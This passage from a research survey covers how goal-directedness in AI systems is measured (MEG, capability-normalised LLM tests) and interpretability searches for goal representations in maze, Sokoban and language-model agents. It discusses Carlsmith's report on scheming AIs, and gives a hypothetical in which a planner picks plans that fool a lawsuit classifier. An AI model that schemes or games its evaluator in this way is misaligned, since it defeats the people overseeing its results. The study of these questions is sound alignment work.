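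Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed a different test in *Discovering agents* (2023). According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, it counts a system as an agent if the system adapts to changes in how its environment works. For example, if someone rewires a lift so that the button for floor 1 leads to floor 2, an agent that knows this will press a different button. The test gives only a yes-or-no answer, and it requires someone to label certain variables in a causal model as "mechanisms". MacDermott and colleagues object that one can draw essentially the same model without the labels, and the test then finds no agent.

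### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues propose a graded measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). A system's MEG is high if we can predict its choices much better by assuming it optimises a certain utility function than by guessing at random.

In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid with cheese on its left or right, each with probability 1/2. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on and moves left or right. Its hypothesised utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

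This utility function doesn't determine how often the mouse will succeed, because even a mouse that wants cheese can make mistakes. MEG therefore uses a set of models, one for each average utility the mouse could attain. Each model is the highest-entropy (most random) policy that attains its average. For instance, the mouse must get the cheese 80% of the time to attain an average utility of 0.6. It could do this by always succeeding on the left and succeeding 60% of the time on the right, but the most random policy succeeds 80% of the time on each side. Choosing the most random policy avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and its level of success.

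In this example, the models all have the form

$$P(\text{towards the cheese}) = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ is a rationality parameter. At $\beta = 0$ the mouse moves at random, and as $\beta$ grows it goes to the cheese more and more reliably. A negative $\beta$ describes a mouse that tends to move away from it.

The score of a policy $\pi$ for a utility function $U$ is

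$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D \left(\log \pi'(D \mid \text{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

Here $\Pi_U$ is the set of models, $D$ is a decision, $\text{Pa}_D$ is the information available for that decision, and $|D|$ is the number of options. The formula takes the model that best predicts the actual choices and compares its average log-score with that of a random guess.

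Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. The best model has $\beta = \log 2 \approx 0.69$, which predicts that the mouse goes to the cheese with the same probability. Its average log-score is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess scores log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable and gets the maximum of 0.69.

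MacDermott and colleagues interpret these numbers as amounts of evidence. If the mouse goes to the cheese in 16 of 20 trials, this record is about 47 times as probable under the 80% model as under random movement. If it goes there in all 20, the record is about a million times as probable under a model in which it always goes to the cheese as under random movement.

A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the model with an infinitely negative $\beta$ predicts it perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. They mention that one could make the score negative for any policy that does worse than chance. Without that change, a high score for collisions could mean that a robot seeks them or avoids them, so an engineer would want the signed score or at least a note of the direction.

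#### Three properties

MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling the utility function doesn't change the MEG score. This matters because utilities of 1 and −1 express the same preference as 2 and −2. Under a simpler measure with $\beta$ fixed at 1, the log-score of a mouse that always goes to the cheese would be −0.13 with the first pair of utilities and −0.018 with the second. MEG gives both pairs the same score because it can halve $\beta$ when the utilities double.

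The score ranges from 0, when the system acts completely at random, to a maximum of the sum of $\log |D|$ over all decisions. A policy reaches this maximum if it is the only best policy or the only worst one. The maximum is 0.69 for one two-way choice and 6.9 for ten, so a robot that makes more decisions can get a higher score without being more single-minded.

Finally, the score is 0 for anything the system can't influence. If the delivery robot has no effect on the weather, its MEG with respect to sunshine is 0, even if it happens to make all its deliveries on sunny days.

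Another theorem is that if the robot's moves affect a customer's satisfaction only through where the parcel ends up, the robot's MEG for the parcel's location is at least as high as its MEG for the customer's satisfaction. An observer can therefore find evidence of a distant goal by studying a nearer one. But a high score for the parcel's location doesn't show whether the robot wants the parcel there as an end in itself or as a means to something else. Guaranteeing the customer's satisfaction in some other way, as in a test of intention, could help distinguish the two.

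#### Testing the measure on a cliff

An observer who doesn't know an agent's utility function can choose some variables, try many utility functions over them, and keep the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tested this method and the version for a known utility function in a simulated 4-by-10 grid. The agent has to reach a corner without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. The reward is 10 for reaching that corner, −10 for falling off the cliff and −1 on any other square.

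They took the best policy for this reward and replaced some of its moves with random ones. Its MEG for the true reward was 2.4 with 10% random moves, 0.2 with 50%, and almost 0 with 80%. But when they used a neural network to search for a utility function over the agent's positions, they found one for which the policy with 10% random moves scored 26.1. This function therefore predicted the policy's behaviour much better than the reward the policy was built to maximise.

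One likely reason is that MEG's models make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas the researchers' policy was as likely to make a random move beside the cliff as anywhere else. The score therefore depends both on what the system is trying to do and on whether its mistakes follow the same pattern as those of MEG's models.

In a second experiment, the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to two, three and four. The best policy's score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9, respectively. Achieving an easier goal is weaker evidence of goal-directedness because more policies achieve it, including policies that don't pursue it. The score with an unknown utility stayed between 32 and 36 because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal predicted this well. Similarly, if the delivery robot can leave a parcel in any of four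 rooms and always picks the nearest one, the measure will suggest that its goal is to reach that particular room.

#### Variables and environments

The result depends heavily on which variables the observer includes. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would be uninformative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. Considering only outcomes avoids this problem, but the observer may leave out the outcome that matters. A low score means only that the chosen variables provide little evidence of a goal, and the system may still be pursuing something that nobody measured.

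The score also depends on the environment. Suppose a mouse always runs right, and the cheese is always on the right. Its MEG is 0.69 with respect to both the cheese and being on the right. If the experimenters put the cheese on a random side, the mouse's score for the cheese drops to 0, while its score for being on the right stays at 0.69. CoinRun has the same problem, because an observer who saw only the training levels could calculate the agent's score for the coin exactly and still be wrong about where the agent would go once the coin was moved.

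To compute MEG, observers have to be able to run different policies in the environment, so a log of past behaviour isn't enough. The calculation may also be infeasible in large environments. MacDermott and colleagues describe their experiments as preliminary.

### Does a model use the abilities it has?

A robot that fails to deliver a parcel may lack the ability to find the room, or it may be able to find it but not make much effort. MEG gives both a low score if their movements look equally random. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and measure it as

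$$GD = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi' \in \Pi_c} \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi'}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

Here $R_\pi$ is the model's result, $R_{\pi_0}$ is the result of acting at random, and $\Pi_c$ is the set of policies with the same relevant capabilities as the model. A score of 1 means the model did as well as its capabilities allow, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

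For example, suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give an average height of 15 cm. The model could reach 18 cm if it measured as well as it can, but it reaches 17 cm, so its score is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67. Another model that measures badly and could reach only 16 cm scores 1 if it reaches that height, even though its tower is shorter.

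#### How the researchers estimate capability

Calculating the denominator requires knowing what a model could do if it tried. Everitt and colleagues estimate this by testing the model on each part of the task separately. In one test, they ask a model to find the height of a single block between 5 and 10 cm tall. Each measurement has random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the height. The model can take any number of measurements, and the researchers record how far off its final answer is.

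They then simulate the tower task 10,000 times, adding these errors to the true heights and choosing the two blocks that appear tallest. The average result estimates how well the model would do if it measured as carefully as it did in the separate test.

There were four main tasks:

- **Information gathering:** build the tallest tower from two blocks after measuring them.
- **Cognitive effort:** divide blocks of known height into two towers that are as equal as possible.
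- **Plan and execute:** solve the same problem and build the towers, while 20% of actions go wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia text sometimes appears.
- **Combined:** do all this without knowing the heights in advance.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Each model did every task and subtask with 3, 4 and 5 blocks, 30 times each.

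#### What they found

Most models didn't fully use their capabilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but they seemed to fall somewhat short on the two tasks that involved measuring. Their shortfall was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. In one run with five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure them several times, but did not. Its towers were less equal in height than they could have been. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were excellent at building towers they were told to build, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers.

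The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the ranking was also similar in a test of whether a model would rebuild a tower of 15 blocks that kept collapsing. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on the information-gathering task, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with the encouragement, it performed well below what its measuring skill would have allowed.

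Models often do worse on long texts, which could explain some of these results. To check this, the researchers guided the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they received the whole task at once, so length is not the full explanation. Another possible explanation is that the models knew how to do each part but not how to combine them. This is less likely because the models nearly always had the right approach in the logs, though the researchers had to add a hint to three of the tasks.

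The score covers only the goal in the prompt, which is its biggest limitation for identifying the goals a model pursues. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may have taught models to keep their answers short or finish quickly. A model that takes one measurement and stops could be pursuing such a goal very effectively. Its low score would then be evidence of a conflict between goals rather than of weak goal-directedness.

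All eight models date from 2024 or early 2025, so we can infer little about current systems from their ranking. The researchers also tried reasoning models but couldn't evaluate them systematically, because these models often invented the environment's responses. More recently, Arghal and colleagues used a different method to separate ability from goals in their maze experiments. After testing the agent's basic abilities, they rearranged the mazes without changing their difficulty, so a harder task can't be the reason if the agent does worse in a rearranged maze.

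### Different goals and beliefs can produce the same behaviour

Measures of this kind have to assume something about how well a system pursues its goal. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that behaviour alone can't show whether that assumption is right, because many combinations of a goal and a degree or kind of rationality would produce any given policy. They also showed that preferring the simplest combination doesn't solve the problem, because some badly wrong combinations are about as simple as the true one.

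A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time could value cheese at 1 and have a rationality of 0.69, or value it at 2 and have a rationality of 0.35. It could also value cheese at −1 and have a rationality of −0.69, meaning it hates cheese but tends to choose what it hates. All three combinations predict the same movements.

This matters when engineers improve a system. Suppose the delivery robot often scrapes door frames. A better search for routes will stop the scraping if the current search is poor, but will make the robot scrape more if scraping somehow lowers its learned cost. The engineers can find out which explanation is right if the search is a separate module they can test on problems with known answers.

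Beliefs cause a similar problem. In the earlier example, the stairs to room 12 take 6 steps, with a 10% risk of damage, and the corridor takes 10 steps, with a 2% risk. A robot that counts damage as 20 steps will take the stairs. A robot that counts it as 100 steps will also take them if it wrongly believes the risk on the stairs is only 3%, because it then expects the equivalent of 9 steps for the stairs and 12 for the corridor. An observer who sees both robots on the stairs can't tell which one gives damage little weight and which one is misinformed.

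*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves in general that if an agent does badly at a set of achievable goals, one can construct a false world model in which the same policy does nearly as well as possible. The agent's failures would make sense in a different environment, so an observer who sees only the policy can't determine what the agent believes about its environment.

They also show when behaviour does reveal a belief. Suppose a stiff door opens on 70% of pushes. For different values of $r$, researchers ask an agent to choose between two goals for its next 100 pushes: having the door open exactly $r$ times or exactly $r + 1$ times. An agent that knows the true probability will choose the larger number until $r$ reaches 70, then switch to the smaller. From the switching point, the researchers estimate that the agent expects the door to open on 70.5/101, or 69.8%,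 of pushes.

The estimate is less precise if the agent doesn't always choose well. Let $\delta$ be the largest share by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. With $n$ tries and a true probability $P$, the error is at most

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P)$$

For the door, this is about 0.7 percentage points if $\delta$ is 0.01, and 3.2 points if $\delta$ is 0.1.

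To decide which of these estimates to trust, researchers need to know the true probability or have a good estimate of it. Lu and colleagues tried this in a simulated maze. The agent consistently fetched a key and opened a door when they put both in places where its knowledge had passed the check, but it often got stuck in loops when they put a pen and paper in places where its knowledge had failed.

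This method infers an agent's beliefs by assuming that the agent pursues the goals it receives. MEG instead assesses goals by assuming that the agent's beliefs are accurate, since its models choose actions based on how the environment actually works. Researchers who know neither the goal nor the beliefs can't simply combine the two methods, because each requires the information that the other is meant to provide.

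### What behaviour reveals about new situations

Observers who know a system's utility function and have watched it for a long time may still be unable to predict what it will do in changed circumstances. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much they can predict. They assume that the system maximises expected utility and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where it was observed.

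Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the observed population, 40% of patients have blood pressure in a certain range. Among these patients, B always works and A works half the time. A hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who all take a second drug that brings their blood pressure into this range.

The observations don't guarantee that the AI would choose B, even though B seems the obvious choice. The other 60% of the original patients had different blood pressure, and nobody has seen how they respond to A or B once a drug has changed it. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit all the observations. In one, B works for 80% of the new patients and A for 20%. In the other, B works for 40% and A for 80%. The AI could hold either model, so the observers can't rule out either choice.

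Their theorem gives the exact condition for ruling out a choice. If $z$ stands for blood pressure in the range, observers can rule out A in this example if

$$P_B(\text{works}, z) + P_A(\text{fails}, z) > 1$$

where the probabilities come from the original population. Here the sum is only 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. If more than two thirds of the original patients had been in the range, with the same success rates, the sum would have exceeded 1 and the observers could have been certain that the AI would not choose A. A new situation is therefore easier to predict if it resembles one that was common during observation.

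Observing the AI in several environments also helps. But if observers know only that some part of the environment will change in an unknown way, they can't rule out any decision, however much they have seen.

Uncertainty about the goal widens the range further. If the AI has the correct goal, its expected advantage from choosing B could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. If it pursues a proxy that is satisfied at least 90% of the time when a treatment works, the guaranteed lower limit falls to −0.64. If nothing connects the proxy to the real outcome, the limit is −1 and the observations are useless. Even when the goal is known, no amount of behaviour can show some of the AI's beliefs, such as whether a patient from a different social group would have done equally well.

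These limits restrict what observers can prove, but observers may still be able to make good guesses, as in the maze experiments on goal generalisation. Such guesses can help in deciding what to test next, but a hospital would want a stronger guarantee before relying on them.

### Is any measure objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard go further and argue that no measure of goal-directedness is objective. In their view, a score such as MEG describes how well a model fits a system, not an underlying property of it. They make a similar case against looking for goals inside networks, but their counterexamples to behavioural measures are about the mouse.

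In one of these, the grid has no cheese. Every strategy is then equally good for getting cheese, so a hungry mouse looks the same as one that wanders at random, and MEG gives both a score of 0. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this follows from the rule about outcomes a system can't influence, but object that 0 is also the highest possible score here, so all behaviours are equally directed towards the cheese. I think this objection fails if the score measures evidence, because 0 is the correct score when an empty grid provides no evidence about whether a mouse wants cheese.

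They also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Here too, a mouse that wants to reach the black hole behaves no differently from one that moves at random. If the utility depends only on where the mouse ends up, MEG is 0, as in the empty grid. If it also depends on how quickly the mouse gets there, some routes may be better than others and MEG can be positive. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the answer depends on how the observer sets up the model. But the two utilities are different hypotheses about what the mouse wants, so it's unsurprising that their scores differ.

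The example with two mice poses a more serious problem. Both mice can smell the cheese and see each other's choices, and they may be competing for the cheese. If one mouse moves away from it, that mouse may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell. To interpret the move, an observer has to consider what each mouse expects the other to do, which depends on what the other expects. MEG leaves out these expectations because it treats everything outside the agent as a fixed environment. Models from game theory can include them, but they require assumptions about the mice's strategies, and the calculations quickly become too large.

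There are two partial solutions. If each mouse responds only to the other's previous move, an observer can draw the causes and effects in time order, without loops. The observer can also treat the second mouse's habits as part of the environment and measure the first mouse against them. This may work well for two delivery robots that share a lift, until one learns from the other and changes its habits. The observer would then have to measure again, and the earlier score might poorly predict what the robots do next.

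Every score is relative to a model whose variables the observers choose, but they can still test their models against behaviour. Suppose one observer thinks the mouse wants cheese and another thinks it wants to be on the right. As long as the cheese is on the right, both predict the mouse's movements equally well. When they move the cheese to the left, only one of them will be correct, and they can agree on which one by seeing where the mouse goes, even if they disagree about what goals really are.

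Given this reply, researchers can still claim that one goal predicts behaviour better than another in a particular range of situations. They can't claim that a system has a single true degree of goal-directedness, since a different choice of variables would give a different number. Rajcic and Søgaard seem close to this position, because they accept that such measures may be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only in suitable settings.

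Rajcic and Søgaard would rather study agents in realistic simulations with other agents, and observe features such as persistence without first defining a goal. They concede that people may use AI agents differently in future, which would make today's simulations less relevant. A simulation is a good way to find behaviour that no one thought to look for, and it could include the second mouse. But someone still has to decide what to simulate and record, and researchers won't find out that a delivery robot leaves fire doors open if the simulated office has none.

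## Do trained networks contain a part that holds the goal?

Someone who only watches a robot can't always separate its goal from its beliefs, but engineers can also look inside. If the robot runs on a STRIPS planner, they will find a goal formula they can edit. A single trained network has no such formula, but researchers disagree about whether training still produces a part that holds the goal and that engineers could rewrite without breaking the rest of the network.

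### The dispute over a goal slot

*Scheming AIs*, a 2023 report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, distinguishes "clean" from "messy" goal-directedness. A network with clean goal-directedness has a slot that holds its goal and an engine that pursues it, made up of the network's world model, its reasoning about means and ends, and its other skills. If training changes the goal in the slot, the same engine pursues the new goal. In a network with messy goal-directedness, behaviour comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that different situations activate, and goals, subgoals, beliefs and skills are hard to separate.

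Carlsmith thinks of this as a spectrum, with humans somewhere in the middle. People can work out how to do tasks they have never done before, which takes general reasoning about means and ends. But their desires can also be triggered by the situation, as when someone may not want a cookie until they walk past the jar. He expects varied environments to favour explicit reasoning, and pressure to act quickly in a narrow range of situations to favour heuristics.

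Goals and skills can also be hard to separate. Carlsmith imagines two equally able people applying for a job on a factory farm, one who loves the work and one who is an animal-rights advocate and wants to donate the wages. The advocate will probably do the job worse, however hard he tries, because his compassion affects how he handles the animals as well as what he wants to achieve. If a network is like this, engineers may be unable to change its goal without also changing how well it works.

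In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth proposes a use for clean goal-directedness that he calls "retargeting the search". Researchers would find the network's internal concept of what they want it to pursue, such as the user's intention, and the process it uses to search for ways to achieve things. They would then make that concept the target of the search. The method assumes that trained networks contain a general search process and concepts that people can recognise, and Wentworth accepts that either assumption could fail. If both hold, he argues, the method would eliminate the problem of a network learning a different goal from the specified one, although people would still have to choose the right target.

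In the comments, one reader objected that efficient search depends on shortcuts that suit only one goal. The chess program Stockfish judges positions by how likely they are to lead to a win. If someone wanted it to keep as many pawns as possible instead, those judgements would be of little use, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. Wentworth answered a similar objection by saying that some methods generate shortcuts for many goals. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, a helpful estimate of how far away any destination is. A trained delivery robot could well have both kinds of knowledge. Its map of the building would help it reach any room, while a habit of swinging wide before the door of room 12 would help it reach only that room.

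Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the idea of a goal slot. They use the term "goal realism" for the view that goals are the underlying explanation of what a system does. They prefer "goal reductionism", the view that a network learns many context-dependent heuristics and people may then describe the resulting behaviour as pursuing a goal. As one reason, they quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that a fully separate slot is inefficient because the network must keep information that is irrelevant to its current goal, in case it is useful for another goal, and give up shortcuts that work only for the current one.

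Belrose and Pope add that even a system with an explicit internal objective may not pursue it. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to propose plans for an operation. A classifier estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The system's behavior depends on the proposed plans as well as the classifier. If the language model proposes an enormous number of plans, Belrose and Pope expect the winner to be one that fools the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate, rather than a clever scheme to prevent lawsuits.

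Tian and colleagues' planners found plans that were good only according to their world model, which makes this prediction plausible. But the objective still matters in the hospital example, because the system would choose different plans if engineers replaced the lawsuit classifier with one that predicts infections. Changing the part that scores plans can therefore be useful even if that part doesn't fully determine which goal the system pursues. Belrose has also described the criticism of goal realism as "an argument in the alternative". The essay's main claim, about how likely AI systems are to scheme against people, doesn't depend on this criticism.

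Behaviour alone is poor evidence of whether a network contains a part that holds the goal. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* points out that a program could solve mazes with good heuristics or with a depth-first search, which follows each path to its end and then backs up. A reader of the post replied that the two programs would behave differently in some mazes and look the same only in the ones people had tried. Someone who can't try every maze has to look at the mechanism to tell the programs apart.

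Researchers use two methods to look for a part that holds the goal. They can train a probe to read information from the network's activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. They can also edit the activations and check whether the behaviour changes to match. A successful probe shows only that the information is there. A delivery robot's network might record the colour of the carpet because the camera shows it, without ever using it to choose a route. To show that a part of the network holds the goal, researchers would have to read the goal from that part, write a different goal into it, and find that the network pursues the new goal as competently as the old one.

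### A maze network with a movable target

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) came fairly close to this with one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese had been in the top right corner. When it was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the agent had to choose between the two. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. They could predict its choice 82.4% of the time from only three distances in each maze. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which affected the choice even after they accounted for the number of steps. A planner seeking cheese would go by the number of steps, since it can't go through walls. Nearby cheese seems to activate the agent's tendency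 to seek it, much as the jar activates the desire for a cookie.

They then looked for activations that tracked the position of the cheese. About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. In 11 of these channels, the high values were at the position of the cheese. To test whether the network used these 11 channels, the researchers replaced their contents with values from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

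Setting a single activation in one channel to a large positive value often made the agent walk to the matching part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. The edit sometimes failed, especially when that part of the maze was far from the path to the top right corner.

To measure this, Mini and colleagues took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct steps along a path. In 13-by-13 mazes, this average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. At those rates, the agent would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move 1.3% and 2.6% of the time. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways.

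This is strong evidence that the network contains a target that affects where it goes, but weaker evidence of a goal slot, because the channels hold the location of the cheese. Editing them makes the network act as if the cheese were somewhere else, which is closer to changing a belief than a goal. Similarly, if engineers swapped rooms 12 and 14 on the delivery robot's map, it would take the parcel to room 14 but would still be trying to reach room 12. To change the maze agent's goal in the fuller sense, the researchers would have had to make it seek something other than cheese. They also found circuits only for its tendency to go to the cheese, not for its tendency to go to the corner.

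### Plans inside a Sokoban network

An agent that has to plan needs more than a target. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network with 1.29 million parameters that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in planner.

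Taufeeque and colleagues wanted to know whether the network represents its plan and acts on it. Showing this requires that a simple probe can read the future actions from the network's activations, and that edits that change the probe's output also change the actions to match. At about the same time, Bush and colleagues showed this for a similar representation on simple handmade levels. Taufeeque and colleagues used levels that require long-term planning and needed a more precise way of editing.

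Their probe multiplies the activations $h$ by a list of weights $p$ and adds up the results, which gives a score for a statement such as "the box on this square will move up". To raise the score to at least $\alpha$ with the smallest possible change, they replace $h$ with

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)$$

For example, if $h$ is (1, 2) and $p$ is (2, 0), the score is 2. Raising it to 6 changes $h$ to (3, 2). The second number stays the same because the probe doesn't use it.

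They found a large difference between what they could read and what they could change. In this table, the reading score (F1) combines missed and false detections, and its maximum is 100:

| What the probe reads | Reading score | Edits that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Direction a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% |
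| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

Taufeeque and colleagues' edits suggest that the network works mainly with the paths of the boxes, which the box probe could predict up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. If they had only trained probes, they might have concluded that the network plans in terms of its own moves, or of which box comes next. Many of the failed edits would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end. The success rate was 82.5% when the researchers counted an edit as successful if it could redirect the box in at least one direction that avoided such a dead end.

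People can read and partly rewrite the network's plan, but a plan is a means to a goal. When the researchers forced a bad plan on the network and then stopped editing, it usually found and followed a better one. Some part of the network evidently still favoured plans that solve the level, and the edits hadn't changed it.

The researchers looked for a part of the network that holds the goal and didn't find one. They trained a probe to read how good each plan was, but it failed. They also found no correlation between how much the network gained from extra thinking time on a level and how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine on that level. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans and choose the best. It may instead use heuristics to improve one plan step by step. If so, there might be no single place where it compares plans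 with a goal.

There is better evidence for something like Carlsmith's engine. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a follow-up study, describes how plans spread across the network's internal map of the level. On a large 40-by-40 level, the plan faded after 10 to 15 squares and the network failed. When the researchers adjusted the network's weights so that the plan faded less, the network solved the level. This improved its planning without changing its goal. Making the network use its planning skill for a different goal, such as pushing boxes into the corners, would be much stronger evidence for goal realism.

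### A language model in a grid world

The goal might be easier to find in a language model, which is given its goal in a prompt, than in a network trained on a single game. Arghal and colleagues looked inside their maze agent, which had sometimes picked up a useless key. The agent was OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, and it received each maze as a grid of text symbols.

#### What the probes could read

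The researchers recorded the model's activations just before it began its written reasoning, and trained probes on them to identify what each square contained. A non-linear probe, itself a small neural network, was right about 70% of the time, and 75.7% on 11-by-11 grids. A linear probe was right only 39.1% of the time on those grids. The non-linear probe correctly labelled 83% to 99% of goal squares, depending on grid size, but it also labelled some neighbouring squares as the goal. It identified walls poorly. The model therefore seems to have a rough map of where it and the goal are.

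The probes' accuracy also depended on when the researchers applied them. After the model had written its reasoning, accuracy for the map fell from 75% to 60%, while accuracy for the model's next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Sen Sharma and colleagues' experiments similarly suggested that a model recomputes its goal from the text when needed. An engineer looking for a goal stored permanently in one place could miss one that the model represents only at certain moments.

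Arghal and colleagues used the decoded map to distinguish bad moves from reasonable moves based on wrong beliefs. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid would have been right on the decoded one. The researchers infer that many of the failures came from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

This is a sensible way to include beliefs, which behavioural measures struggle with, but the figure probably overstates how much the map explains. In an open area, two of the four possible moves often bring the agent closer to the goal, so some bad moves will look right by chance on a map with the goal in the wrong place. The true grid also predicted the agent's moves better than the decoded one, since about 87% of moves were right on the true grid and 82.5% on the decoded grid. If the probe had recovered exactly what the model believed,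 the decoded grid should have done at least as well.

A further test with the key fits the messy view. The researchers built mazes with two equally short routes and put a useless key on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in the same mazes without a key. Like nearby cheese in the maze network, the key seems to have activated a tendency that competed with the main goal.

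#### What the edits could change

To test whether the model uses the information, the researchers ran it on two versions of a 7-by-7 grid that differed in where either the agent or the goal was. They chose pairs for which no move was right in both versions, then copied activations from one run into the other, a method called activation patching. Copying activations at a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts across three layers, but copying them at all layers always did. In a control test where the same move was right in both versions, patching left the move unchanged all 144 times.

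Replacing the activations at every layer changed the model's move, both at the symbols that describe the grid and at the point just before the answer. This success is less informative than it may seem, because replacing every layer's activations for the grid symbols is almost the same as showing the model the other grid, which would be expected to change the move. The failures are more interesting, since even replacing the whole description of the grid at one layer had no effect. Later parts of the model may still be able to get the original information from the other layers.

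Arghal and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary and leave open whether a well-chosen group of layers would be enough. Sen Sharma and colleagues had more success when they edited their whole group of goal heads at once. In both studies, the information was spread out or available in several places, so a compact slot for the goal is unlikely in these tasks. Researchers might still be able to edit the model's goal if they find enough of those places.

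### Detecting goal-directedness from the inside

Some researchers have tried to detect from a network's internals whether it is goal-directed, without first finding a particular goal. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) train a classifier to distinguish between random policies, policies that are nearly optimal for a randomly chosen reward function, and policies that are nearly optimal for a sparse reward function, which gives rewards in only a few states. Sparse rewards should favour policies that look far ahead.

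They define a policy's goal-directedness as how much more likely it is to come from the more goal-directed source. If both sources are equally common to begin with, and the classifier gives a probability $q$ that the policy came from the more goal-directed one, the score is

$$G = \frac{q}{1-q}$$

A policy with $q = 0.8$ has a score of 4.

In artificial environments with ten states, the best clue was whether a policy chose actions that left it in the same state, which random policies did more often. Policies with higher scores also tended to reach more states, as expected from Turner and colleagues' work on keeping options open.

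To approximate sparse and dense rewards in a language model, Xu and Rivera fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems, with a training signal from either one random token in each text or all of them. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two versions by their activations. On models fine-tuned with a different set of maths problems, the classifier scored those trained on one token highest, those trained on ten lower, and those trained on all tokens lowest.

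The classifier thus learned something that carried over to new data, but it is doubtful that this was goal-directedness. Learning from one token per text gives a model less information, with no obvious reason for it to look further ahead. The classifier may instead have detected how much the fine-tuning had changed the model. Rajcic and Søgaard criticise the assumption that sparse training corresponds to goal-directedness. Even if that assumption is correct, the score wouldn't show what the goal is.

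Rajcic and Søgaard then tried to identify networks' goals from their weights. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and used another classifier to predict from the finished weights which task each network had learned. Neither a linear nor a non-linear classifier did better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded in a network, because many different sets of weights can achieve the same goal.

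For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight $a$ and then by a weight $b$. Networks with weights (2, 3) and (−2, −3) both multiply the input by 6, while (2, −3) and (−2, 3) both multiply it by −6. For either task, each weight is positive in one network and negative in the other, so no linear classifier can separate the two groups by their weights. The weights still fully determine the task, even though it is hard to read from a raw list of them. Anyone can identify it by multiplying the weights or giving the network an input.

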